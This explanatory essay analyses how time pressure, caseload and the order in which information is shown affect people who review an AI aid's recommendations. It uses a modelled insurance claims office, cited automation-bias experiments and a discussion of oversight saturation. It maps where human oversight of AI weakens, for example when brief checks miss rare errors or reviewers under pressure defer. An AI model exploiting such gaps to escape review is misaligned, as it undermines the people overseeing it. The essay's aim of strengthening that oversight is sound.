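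A convenient unit for the tally is the natural logarithm of the odds, since independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. In the claims office, the odds that a recommendation is right are 94 to 6, so the head start is

$$h = \ln\frac{0.94}{0.06} \approx 2.75$$

The evidence in the file against a recommendation has to exceed 2.75 units before overruling becomes the better choice. Suppose that when a recommendation is wrong, each minute of reading adds on average $\mu = 0.46$ units of evidence against it. The average total is then about 1.65 after 3.6 minutes, well short of the threshold, and just reaches it after six minutes.

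Evidence arrives unevenly, so some reviewers find the decisive page early and others never reach it. If it comes in many small independent pieces, the total after $t$ minutes varies around $\mu t$ with a variance of $2\mu t$, and the catch rate is

$$C(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu t - h}{\sqrt{2\mu t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same model gives the accuracy of a reviewer who judges the file without knowing the recommendation, if both answers are equally likely beforehand. That reviewer has no head start to overcome.

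| Minutes per claim | Claims judged correctly without the recommendation | Wrong recommendations caught with the head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 9% |
| 3.6 | 82% | 27% |
| 6 | 88% | 50% |
| 12 | 95% | 80% |

The value of 0.46 is an assumption that sets the catch rate for a six-minute review at 50%. The formula then gives the other catch rates, which happen to fall close to the 30% and 80% already assumed in the example. This shows that a reviewer who weighs everything correctly could produce those invented figures, though it proves nothing about real offices.

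The catch rate falls much faster than the reviewer's ability to judge a file. A reviewer with one minute and no recommendation would still be right on 68% of claims, much better than guessing. But if the same reviewer sees the recommendation, they catch almost none of its errors, because one minute of reading hardly ever produces enough evidence to outweigh a 94% track record.

Real people seem to use advice less tidily. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people each make 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. Half the decisions came with advice that was right 90% of the time. Right advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%.

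The researchers fitted a model in which two tallies of evidence, one for each answer, race to a threshold. Advice mainly slowed the tally for the opposite answer and did little to speed up the one it favoured. They also tested a version in which advice could change how much evidence each answer needed, which is mathematically the same as a head start. They found no support for that version, so describing advice as a head start is a simplification.

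The difference matters for deadlines because a fixed head start counts for less the longer someone reads, whereas contrary evidence that builds slowly keeps building slowly throughout. Participants in the aircraft experiment took an average of 2.48 seconds to correctly override wrong advice, compared with 2.02 seconds for matching decisions without advice. They had up to eight seconds, so the limit rarely stopped them. With a shorter limit, correct overrides would have been the decisions most likely to run out of time.

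These participants also had an unusual reason to be careful, because wrongly accepting advice cost them nine times as much of their bonus as wrongly rejecting it. They knew from the instructions that wrong acceptances would cost substantially more, but they didn't know the exact ratio. Strickland and colleagues expect that people might use advice differently if wrong acceptances cost little, or if the aid clearly outperformed them.

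### When more dependence helps

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009) provides the best support for the popular explanation. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task, with an aid whose reliability the researchers varied. Those with less time to evaluate the aid's recommendations depended on it more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed performance when its reliability was low.

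The paper suggests that time pressure could even be used to stop people from ignoring good aids. That would be a poor fit for an office that employs reviewers to find the aid's mistakes. Time pressure raises scores by discouraging people from checking the aid, which works only while the aid is reliable.

The benefit of time pressure also has limits. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes an earlier study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid itself. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. The 2013 experiment varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when they were easy to find, since someone who can see the target right away has little to gain from advice.

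A more recent experiment used an aid about as accurate as the one in the claims office. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people in the United States pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

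The system's answers improved participants' accuracy at every speed, most of all when time was short, but participants still averaged below 92.3%. They were there to correct the system but mostly struggled to do so, and when it was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three speeds.

Two features of the design limit what this implies about review. The photographs disappeared before the system gave its answer, so participants couldn't check the answer against them, whereas a claims reviewer can usually reopen the file if there is time. Each participant also saw only two wrong answers from the system at each speed, so the experiment is better evidence about the benefit of good advice than about the harm of bad advice. An earlier version with different faces showed the same pattern, but the effects weren't statistically significant. The researchers suspected that those faces were too easy, leaving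 little room for the system to help.

### What the luggage-screening study found

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020, though later papers usually date it to 2022) is cited on both sides of this debate. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with an unreliable one.

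In one experiment, participants with an aid saw its advice before inspecting for themselves, and the shorter time limit worsened performance with or without the aid. In a second experiment, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for people without an aid. Neither experiment found that time pressure improved performance. In both, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid by itself.

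Later papers cite Rieger and Manzey's study in support of opposite conclusions. Rosbach and colleagues list it among studies that found reduced reliance when time was short. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, write that its participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations, and cite it as a sign that pressure may increase over-reliance. The study's abstract supports neither reading. It reports that pressure made performance worse and that late advice could prevent this, but it doesn't state whether people followed the aid more or less often.

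Poor performance is easy to confuse with overreliance on an automated aid. A hurried screener who misses a knife may have trusted a wrong "no threat" from the aid or ignored a correct warning. Both errors lower performance, but only the first is overreliance.

### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance directly, and they measured how often wrong advice did damage separately from how much damage it did. Their 28 experts judged half the images against a 10-second countdown and half without one, both alone and with the AI model's prediction. The researchers counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells.

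In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, experts switched from their own side of the threshold to the AI's. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, so the rate of automation bias was 7% (38 of 560). At this threshold, the advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected, although it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

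The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The rate would be higher among only the cases in which the reviewer's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong.

There were 19 of these errors in the 280 assessments with a countdown and 19 in the 280 without. But the errors were larger under the countdown, where the experts' final estimates missed the true figure by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers reasonably describe this gap without testing its significance, since each average rests on 19 cases that vary widely. A rough calculation puts the standard error of the eight-point difference at about six points, so the difference could easily be chance.

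The evidence for the rise in reliance is stronger. The researchers measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that ranges from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that this extra reliance made the errors larger, but it probably explains only part of the gap. An expert who would have said 20% alone and then sees a prediction of 60% would settle on about 39% if they gave the prediction a weight of 0.48, and about 42% at a weight of 0.54. The difference is less than three points, even though the prediction was 40 points above the expert's own estimate. To explain the whole gap, reliance would have had to rise much more in the 19 bad cases than it did overall.

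*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on confirmation bias in the same pathology task, reports a rise from 0.49 to 0.55. It too covers 560 assessments, half of them made under time pressure, so it probably analyses the same data and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The experts' average confidence barely moved, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, so asking hurried reviewers how confident they were would not have revealed that they were relying more on the AI.

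The experiment also shows why a hurried professional might want the aid. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, the error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Experts with the AI and only ten seconds were more accurate on average than experts working alone with no time limit.

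More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Across four bands, from under five years' experience to over 15, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up, roughly as much as the countdown raised it. An expert who discounts the AI will reject some good advice along with the bad.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown on each image is an artificial kind of pressure. In a real laboratory, the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting. Pressure in the claims office also comes from the workload, since reviewers have 360 minutes for 100 claims and no timer on any single claim. They can hurry through easy claims to save time for a hard one, provided they recognise it as hard.

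### Why the results disagree

The claim that time pressure always increases over-reliance is too strong. Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Some experiments cited as evidence of over-reliance didn't measure how often participants followed wrong advice.

Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers play drone operators who decided whether to attack, with either 4 or 15 seconds for each decision and with or without AI advice. The researchers expected the shorter limit to increase over-reliance on the AI. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios in which an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those in which it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the moral dilemmas. The paper reports no effect of the time limit on these choices, and it doesn't report how often participants accepted the AI's mistakes.

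People did feel less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4. Having the AI lowered it more, from 75.2 without it to 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues connect the effect of the time limit with over-reliance, but such a small drop in felt responsibility is weak evidence that anyone deferred more. The drop is a reason to worry about how reviewers see their job, but it doesn't measure what they catch.

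Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, come closer to measuring a catch rate. Participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. According to Salatino and colleagues, they also detected fewer of the aid's errors.

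Some participants had a more transparent aid, which showed more of the information behind its advice. Transparency made their decisions more accurate, and they trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. However, it didn't cancel the effect of the deadline. An explanation takes time to read and more time to check, so it is least useful to reviewers with the least time. If managers add explanations because the catch rate is falling, the explanations are unlikely to make up for the lost time.

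The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the task it shortens. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, with separate time limits for forming a first answer and for weighing the AI's suggestion afterwards. The effect of the first limit varied by task. But people who had longer to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it, the opposite of what the popular explanation predicts.

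This makes sense if people need time to change their minds. Participants in that experiment generally stuck to their first answers, and a short limit after the suggestion leaves little chance to be persuaded, so a deadline at that stage could produce under-reliance. A deadline on the first look has a different effect because it weakens the answer that the reviewer has to defend. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments also gave different results depending on whether the advice came before or after the inspection.

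People follow an aid more when a task is hard to judge for themselves, and a deadline changes little if they could judge in half the time. Hua and colleagues note that people without a deadline usually match faces in five or six seconds, so a 10-second limit puts hardly any pressure on them, while a two-second limit is severe.

Finally, relying more on an aid can raise or lower overall performance, depending on how good the aid is. The drone experiment found both effects. Researchers who test only a very accurate aid may miss the harm that pressure does, because reviewers accept too few wrong recommendations to affect the average much.

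Most of these results fit a narrower claim, that deadlines reduce the evidence people gather for themselves. A deadline's effect on how often people follow the aid depends on when they see its advice, how hard the case is and how good they believe the aid to be. Reviewers can catch fewer of the aid's errors whether or not they follow it more often, because a reviewer who hasn't found an error has no grounds for overruling the aid.

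### When deferring is sensible and the review is worthless

Suppose a claims reviewer knows that the aid is right on 94% of claims. In the head-start model, the reviewer's own accuracy is 82% after 3.6 minutes without the recommendation. If the reviewer had to trust one or the other for the whole day's claims, it would be better to trust the aid. Following it leaves 36 wrong decisions in 600. A team that always trusted its own judgement would catch 29 of those 36 errors but overturn about 102 right recommendations, and end the day with around 109 wrong decisions.

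Reviewers can do better by combining the two and overruling the aid only when the evidence against it is strong. In the model, they would then catch about ten errors a day and reverse about four correct decisions, leaving roughly 30 wrong. This is a modest gain for 2,160 minutes of work, and it requires reviewers to weigh the evidence perfectly.

Actual reviewers may do worse than that. In the earlier example, they missed 25 errors a day and overturned 13 correct decisions. The total of 38 wrong decisions was two more than if they had accepted everything unread. In the experiments on luggage, medical images and faces, people with a highly reliable aid also usually did worse than the aid alone. A reviewer who learned this about their own record would have a good reason to stop overruling recommendations.

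It would be unfair to call that reviewer careless or biased. Strickland and colleagues point out that when an aid is more likely to be right than you are, always following it can be the optimal way to use it, even though researchers would classify the occasional wrong result as "misuse". *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, by Collins, discusses an experiment that gave workers between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction. The experimenters had deliberately reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%, and Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them.

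But if reviewers always defer to the aid, the office still sends out 36 wrong decisions a day, as many as it would with no reviewers. Someone whose claim the aid wrongly refused still gets a refusal, though the office can now tell them that a person checked it.

"The aid is usually right" applies equally to every claim in the queue, so a reviewer who relies on it can't tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. If the reviewer defers every time, 94% of claims are decided correctly and the errors in the other 6% are never corrected. The office hired the reviewer to catch those errors, so the reviewer's overall accuracy is the wrong thing to reward.

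If deferring to the aid produces the fewest mistakes, it may be the right policy. But then the office should admit that the aid decides the claims and stop paying for a review that never changes the outcome.

The reply also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a missed error is five times as bad as a false override, because a wrongly refused claimant may be unable to pay rent, while a false override mostly causes delay and extra work. The evidence needed to justify overruling then falls by $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, from 2.75 to 1.14. With the same 3.6 minutes, the reviewers in the model would catch 61% of the errors, or about 22 a day, and overrule about 35 correct recommendations.

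These reviewers make 49 mistakes a day (14 missed errors and 35 false overrides), while reviewers who accept everything without opening a file make 36, all missed errors. But if a missed error counts as five units of harm and a false override as one, the first group does $14 \times 5 + 35 = 105$ units of harm a day and the second does $36 \times 5 = 180$. Whether deferring is better therefore depends on how harmful the office considers each kind of mistake, which a reviewer under a deadline can't work out alone.

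An overall accuracy of 94% can also hide types of claim on which the aid does badly. If it is right on only 60% of claims that involve a foreign policy document, its head start on those claims should be $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ instead of 2.75. Suppose contrary evidence builds up at the usual rate. Reviewers who knew the 60% figure would then catch about 75% of the wrong recommendations in 3.6 minutes. With the same file and the same time, reviewers who knew only the overall figure would give the aid its full head start and catch 27%.

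## Setting the caseload and the rule for when time runs out

An office can't make people read much faster, but it can decide how many claims to give them and which ones deserve a careful reading. It can also decide in advance what happens to claims nobody has reached by the end of the day.

### From staff time to a caseload

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from a simple constraint. If $V$ is the number of cases, $L$ the minutes that a proper review of each one takes and $C$ the minutes that reviewers have, proper review is possible only if

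$$V \times L \le C$$

The claims office has 2,160 minutes of review time a day, enough for 600 reviews of 3.6 minutes, 360 of 6 minutes or 180 of 12 minutes. Managers who start from the time a proper review takes can work out how many of the 600 claims don't fit, while those who start from the 600 claims have to accept 3.6 minutes for each.

All three plans use every available minute, which causes trouble when claims arrive unevenly. A reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't spend that time on the claims that arrive at noon. For one reviewer, if claims arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

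$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \text{average review time}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With 12-minute reviews, the average wait is 48 minutes at 80% and 228 minutes at 95%. At 100% the queue grows without limit. If all six reviewers take claims from one shared queue, the waits fall to about 5 and 35 minutes, but that is still a sevenfold rise. These are long-run averages, and steadier arrivals would shorten them. (An office that receives all its claims overnight only needs the total to fit into the day.)

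To keep some slack, the office might plan to use 80% of its time, which allows 144 careful reviews a day instead of 180. The calculations below use all 2,160 minutes to keep the comparison simple.

The formula also assumes that reviewers spend as long as each case needs, but they can keep the queue short by reading less. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. These examiners presumably had more experience, so the loss of time is the likelier explanation.

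Hiring only delays overload if the work keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years if load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed. The growth rate is an assumption, and the argument is meant for places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and courts. A claims office with a stable number of customers may never face such growth.

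### When output outruns review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

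By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but roughly doubled their approvals without comment. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

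Overall times recovered because more changes bypassed commented human review, not because the company got faster at careful review. Among merged changes that did receive a commented human review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly as human review declined. If review had been catching many serious mistakes, its decline should have let more bad code through and raised that share. Authors opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general.

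These results count against the idea that less human review quickly leads to worse work. Automated reviewers may have caught the mistakes people used to catch, the human approvals may never have caught much, or the mistakes may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they warn that counting reversals misses many defects and maintenance problems. Someone also has to notice a mistake before reversing it. A claims office that counted successful appeals would miss mistakes too, because some people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

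The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so its figures may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and finds a similar trend, with less human review as signs of automation increase. The review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for much of it.

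Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call the general problem "oversight saturation", in which AI agents produce more activity than human overseers can keep up with. They warn that saturation can persist for a long time before any particular failure gets through, so an office that waits for a scandal may discover the problem late. They recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and tracking the age of the queue and the time spent on each case alongside the catch rate for seeded errors. Their report offers an analytical framework but no measurements, so it doesn't establish what the maximum should be.

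### Checking everything briefly or part of it carefully

Suppose the claims office can't hire anyone. It can give all 600 claims 3.6 minutes, or give 180 of them 12 minutes and leave the other 420 to the aid. With the catch rates assumed throughout, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Errors in the claims reviewed | Assumed catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 claims, 3.6 minutes each | 36 | 30% | 10.8 |
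| A random 180, 12 minutes each | 10.8 | 80% | 8.6 |
| A chosen 180 that hold 70% of the errors, 12 minutes each | 25.2 | 80% | 20.2 |

Careful review of random claims is worse than a brief look at everything. It becomes much better if the office can tell where the errors are likely to be. Let $s$ be the share of all errors that the chosen claims hold. Careful review catches more if

$$36 \times s \times 0.80 > 36 \times 0.30, \quad \text{so} \quad s > \frac{0.30}{0.80} = 37.5\%$$

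The number of errors cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the two catch rates, which an office can only estimate. In the earlier example, a test with 100 seeded errors put the catch rate for brief reviews between 22% and 40%. The threshold could then be anywhere from 28% to 50%, even if the other catch rate were exactly 80%.

The comparison also depends on how much each additional check helps. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial summaries that contained planted errors, and could look up a limited number of lines in the original accounts. It caught 32% of the faulty summaries with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped far more than any later one. If human reviewers worked this way, a brief check of everything would be hard to improve on, but the experiment didn't test people and used only 25 faulty summaries for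 each limit.

Very brief checks do much worse in the head-start model from the previous section. Suppose the office's workload doubles to 1,200 claims a day with 72 errors, and each claim gets 1.8 minutes. In the model, the catch rate falls from 27% to about 7%, and the number of errors caught falls from about ten a day to five. The reviewers would catch more errors by checking 600 claims chosen at random and leaving the rest unchecked.

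The 420 claims that go through unread would legally be automated decisions, so the office would need to meet the rules for those or keep a real, if shorter, review of each claim. Leaving the claims unread also means that 10.8 errors a day have no chance of being caught.

### Choosing the claims that need careful review

The most obvious way to decide what to review first is by the aid's confidence. If it attaches a probability to each recommendation, reviewers can start with the least certain. Some software developers already use AI to decide where to focus. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% used it to decide which changes to concentrate on, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

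This works if the aid tends to report low confidence when it is wrong. Suppose the insurer introduces a new policy form, which the aid misreads with high confidence. If 24 of the day's 36 errors are of this kind, the 180 least certain claims contain at most 12 errors. Careful review then catches at most 9.6 of them, fewer than a brief look at every claim would. It catches none of the errors on the new form, because reviewers never see those claims. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, but it didn't test reviewers.

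The office could cover part of this gap by sending reviewers every claim on a new form and every claim of a type that the aid handles badly, regardless of the aid's confidence. If 30 claims a day involve foreign policy documents, and the aid is 60% accurate on them as in the earlier example, it gets 12 wrong. Those 30 claims are 5% of the day's total but contain a third of its errors. However, the office has to recognise the type first, and some new problems look like ordinary claims.

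Selecting claims by stakes aims to reduce harm rather than the number of errors. If errors are no more common in the 180 claims with the most at stake than elsewhere, careful review of those claims would catch only 8.6 errors. But if each error there does twice as much harm as an error elsewhere, those claims account for 46% of the total harm, which is above the 37.5% threshold. The largest claims don't always have the most at stake, because wrongly refusing £300 to a claimant without savings may do more harm than wrongly refusing £3,000 to someone else.

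A random sample protects against mistakes in all these rules. Suppose the 150 claims that look most doubtful hold 24 errors and the next 30 hold 1.2. The office could replace those 30 with 30 drawn at random from the other 450. Reviewers would catch 19.8 errors a day instead of 20.2. Over 20 working days, about 13 of the errors they caught would come from 600 claims the selection rule had passed over. If that number suddenly rose, managers would know the rule was missing something. Without the sample, they could never know whether the chosen claims held 70% of the errors.

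A simulation of the American food-assistance programme SNAP also supports reviewing some cases that the AI doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) estimates how many jurisdictions would reach a target for payment errors. When the AI caught only some of the errors it could find, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by relying on its flags alone, and 25 did so when reviewers also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. But the combined plan gave flagged cases no later ordinary review, so any error that a reviewer failed to fix after seeing the flag could remain.

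### Why people miss rare errors

Selection may also help reviewers miss a smaller share of errors, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If 180 selected claims hold 25.2 errors, 14% of their recommendations are wrong, compared with 6% in the whole queue.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, drew attention to the low prevalence effect in tasks similar to looking for knives in luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises their results: people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

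Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they answered "present", but their ability to tell targets from other objects showed no reliable decline. The shift was large, averaging about 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which may have inflated the average. It was larger when participants learned after every search whether they had been right. Claims reviewers rarely learn this, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them.

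Professionals show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The images carried markings from the detection software of the time. Even with the added cases, about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

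The radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were a test, so the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which makes rarity the more plausible explanation. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), as expected if the radiologists were demanding more evidence there, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

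These percentages don't transfer to the office, because looking for a tumour is different from comparing a claim file with a recommendation. But the shift does resemble the head start in the earlier model, which grows as the aid improves. If a better aid makes errors on only 1% of claims, a 3.6-minute review in the model catches about 5% of those errors. With six errors a day, that is about one caught every three days. A 12-minute review still catches about 61%. An office that improves its aid should therefore expect brief reviews to become less useful, and may get more from a few long ones.

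Rare kinds of error are a further problem, even when errors overall are fairly common. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searching for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In a daily queue of 600 claims, an error with a 0.15% rate would appear less than once a day on average.

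Telling people to be more thorough seems unlikely to fix this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including forced delays and eye trackers that showed people which areas they hadn't searched. In its experiments, students looked for a letter T among Ls. Scattering extra targets among the real trials, with feedback after each one, helped them find more of the real targets. But the benefit depended on how closely the extra targets matched the real ones.

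Seeded errors might therefore improve a review as well as measure it, but the effect depends on how many are added. Becker and colleagues added 50 extra targets to 250 real trials. The same proportion in the claims office would mean 120 test claims a day, which would take 432 minutes to review at the current pace. The ten a day in the earlier test are too few to expect the same benefit. Frequent targets may also make people too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but increased false alarms, although Becker and colleagues found no such increase.

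### What happens to a claim that nobody has reviewed

Suppose 60 claims are still unopened when the office closes. The system can accept the aid's recommendations, hold the claims until the next day or pass them to someone else. If nobody chooses a rule, the software's default will apply.

Accepting the recommendations is the least work for the office that day. At the average error rate, 3.6 of the 60 decisions will be wrong. The true number may be higher, because reviewers often put off the claims that look difficult. Customers lose money when claims are wrongly refused, and the insurer loses money when claims are wrongly paid. The day's figures don't include these losses, so managers can easily mistake this default for efficiency.

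If the office holds the claims, all 60 claimants wait, including about 56 whose recommendations were right. For someone who needs the money for rent, a late payment can cause much of the same harm as a refusal. The next day's reviewers also start with 216 minutes of extra work, a tenth of their capacity. If this happens every day, the backlog reaches 600 claims after ten working days. Holding claims makes the staff shortage visible, which puts pressure on managers to fix it, but it does this by making claimants wait.

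Passing the claims to a senior assessor protects claimants only if the assessor has time to review them. Otherwise, the assessor just inherits the backlog. Sixty careful reviews take 720 minutes, or a working day for two people. The assessor may also assume that a first reviewer has already looked at the file, so the handover should state that nobody has.

When the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, Reid and colleagues want the system to add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They would let automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and keep human review for actions that are novel, irreversible or likely to have serious effects. Slowing the work down suits an insurance office better than a cockpit, where waiting may be the most dangerous choice.

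The claims office could use different defaults for different claims when time runs out. It could pay small claims that the aid recommends paying, since the insurer bears the cost of any errors and can plan for it. It could hold proposed refusals, and pass them to an assessor with reserved time if the claimant urgently needs the money. The office should record any claim it accepts because time ran out as "not reviewed" rather than "accepted", so that it doesn't count the claim as evidence that its reviewers agreed with the aid.

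## Deciding what the reviewer sees first

The caseload determines how many minutes a reviewer has for each claim, but the office also has to choose what the reviewer sees first. Usually the recommendation and the file appear side by side. Showing one before the other is easy to program, but it takes up some of the reviewer's time and tends to replace one kind of mistake with another.

### Five possible orders

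Suppose the aid recommends refusing a claim for a burst pipe because the policy had lapsed, and the renewal notice is on page 14 of the file. The office could present the claim in any of these ways:

1. The recommendation comes with the case. The reviewer sees "refuse, policy lapsed" next to the file and can go straight to the policy dates. This is the quickest order, but it offers no protection against a reviewer who reads only until something seems to confirm the refusal.
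2. The recommendation comes on request. The reviewer sees the file and a button that reveals the aid's answer. Having to click is supposed to make people consider the claim before they ask for help, but a busy reviewer can click immediately every time.
3. The recommendation comes after a recorded judgement. The reviewer reads the file, enters "pay" or "refuse", then sees the recommendation and may change the answer. This is a staged reveal. Its purpose is to prevent anchoring, and it also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought beforehand.
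4. The evidence itself comes in stages. The reviewer sees the policy and notes whether it was in force, then sees the claimant's account and notes whether it describes an insured event, and only at the end sees the recommendation. An old fraud warning on the claimant's record then can't colour the reading of the policy dates. Forensic examiners have a procedure of this kind, linear sequential unmasking, in which they document a mark from the crime scene before they see the suspect's sample.
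5. The reviewer gets a summary of the evidence and no recommendation. There is no answer to copy, although a summary that omits page 14 can mislead as badly as a wrong recommendation.

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that push people to think before they can rely on advice. Examples include making people click to see the recommendation, answer before seeing it, or wait for it.

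In the head-start model, it would not matter whether reviewers saw the recommendation before or after the file, because it adds 2.75 units of evidence either way. Changing the order can help only if seeing the recommendation early changes what people read or how they interpret it.

### How far a visible recommendation pulls experts

Two radiology experiments suggest that what reviewers see first affects their judgment, at least when they are less experienced. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right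 and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they mix the harm of bad advice with the help of good advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates the two by having nine readers judge the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, the lack of effect on the most experienced could be chance. The mammography results suggest that experience reduces the influence of wrong suggestions but doesn't remove it.

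Neither experiment varied the order. They show how much an early recommendation can distort a judgement, and a staged reveal could prevent at most that much distortion.

### What happens when people answer first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared the effects of showing an AI's suggestion at different points in a decision. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants first had to click to see them, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds while shown a message that the AI was processing the image.

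When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion from the start chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time and the right ingredient 8% of the time. Under the three cognitive forcing designs, those rates were 48% and 27%. Participants without any AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

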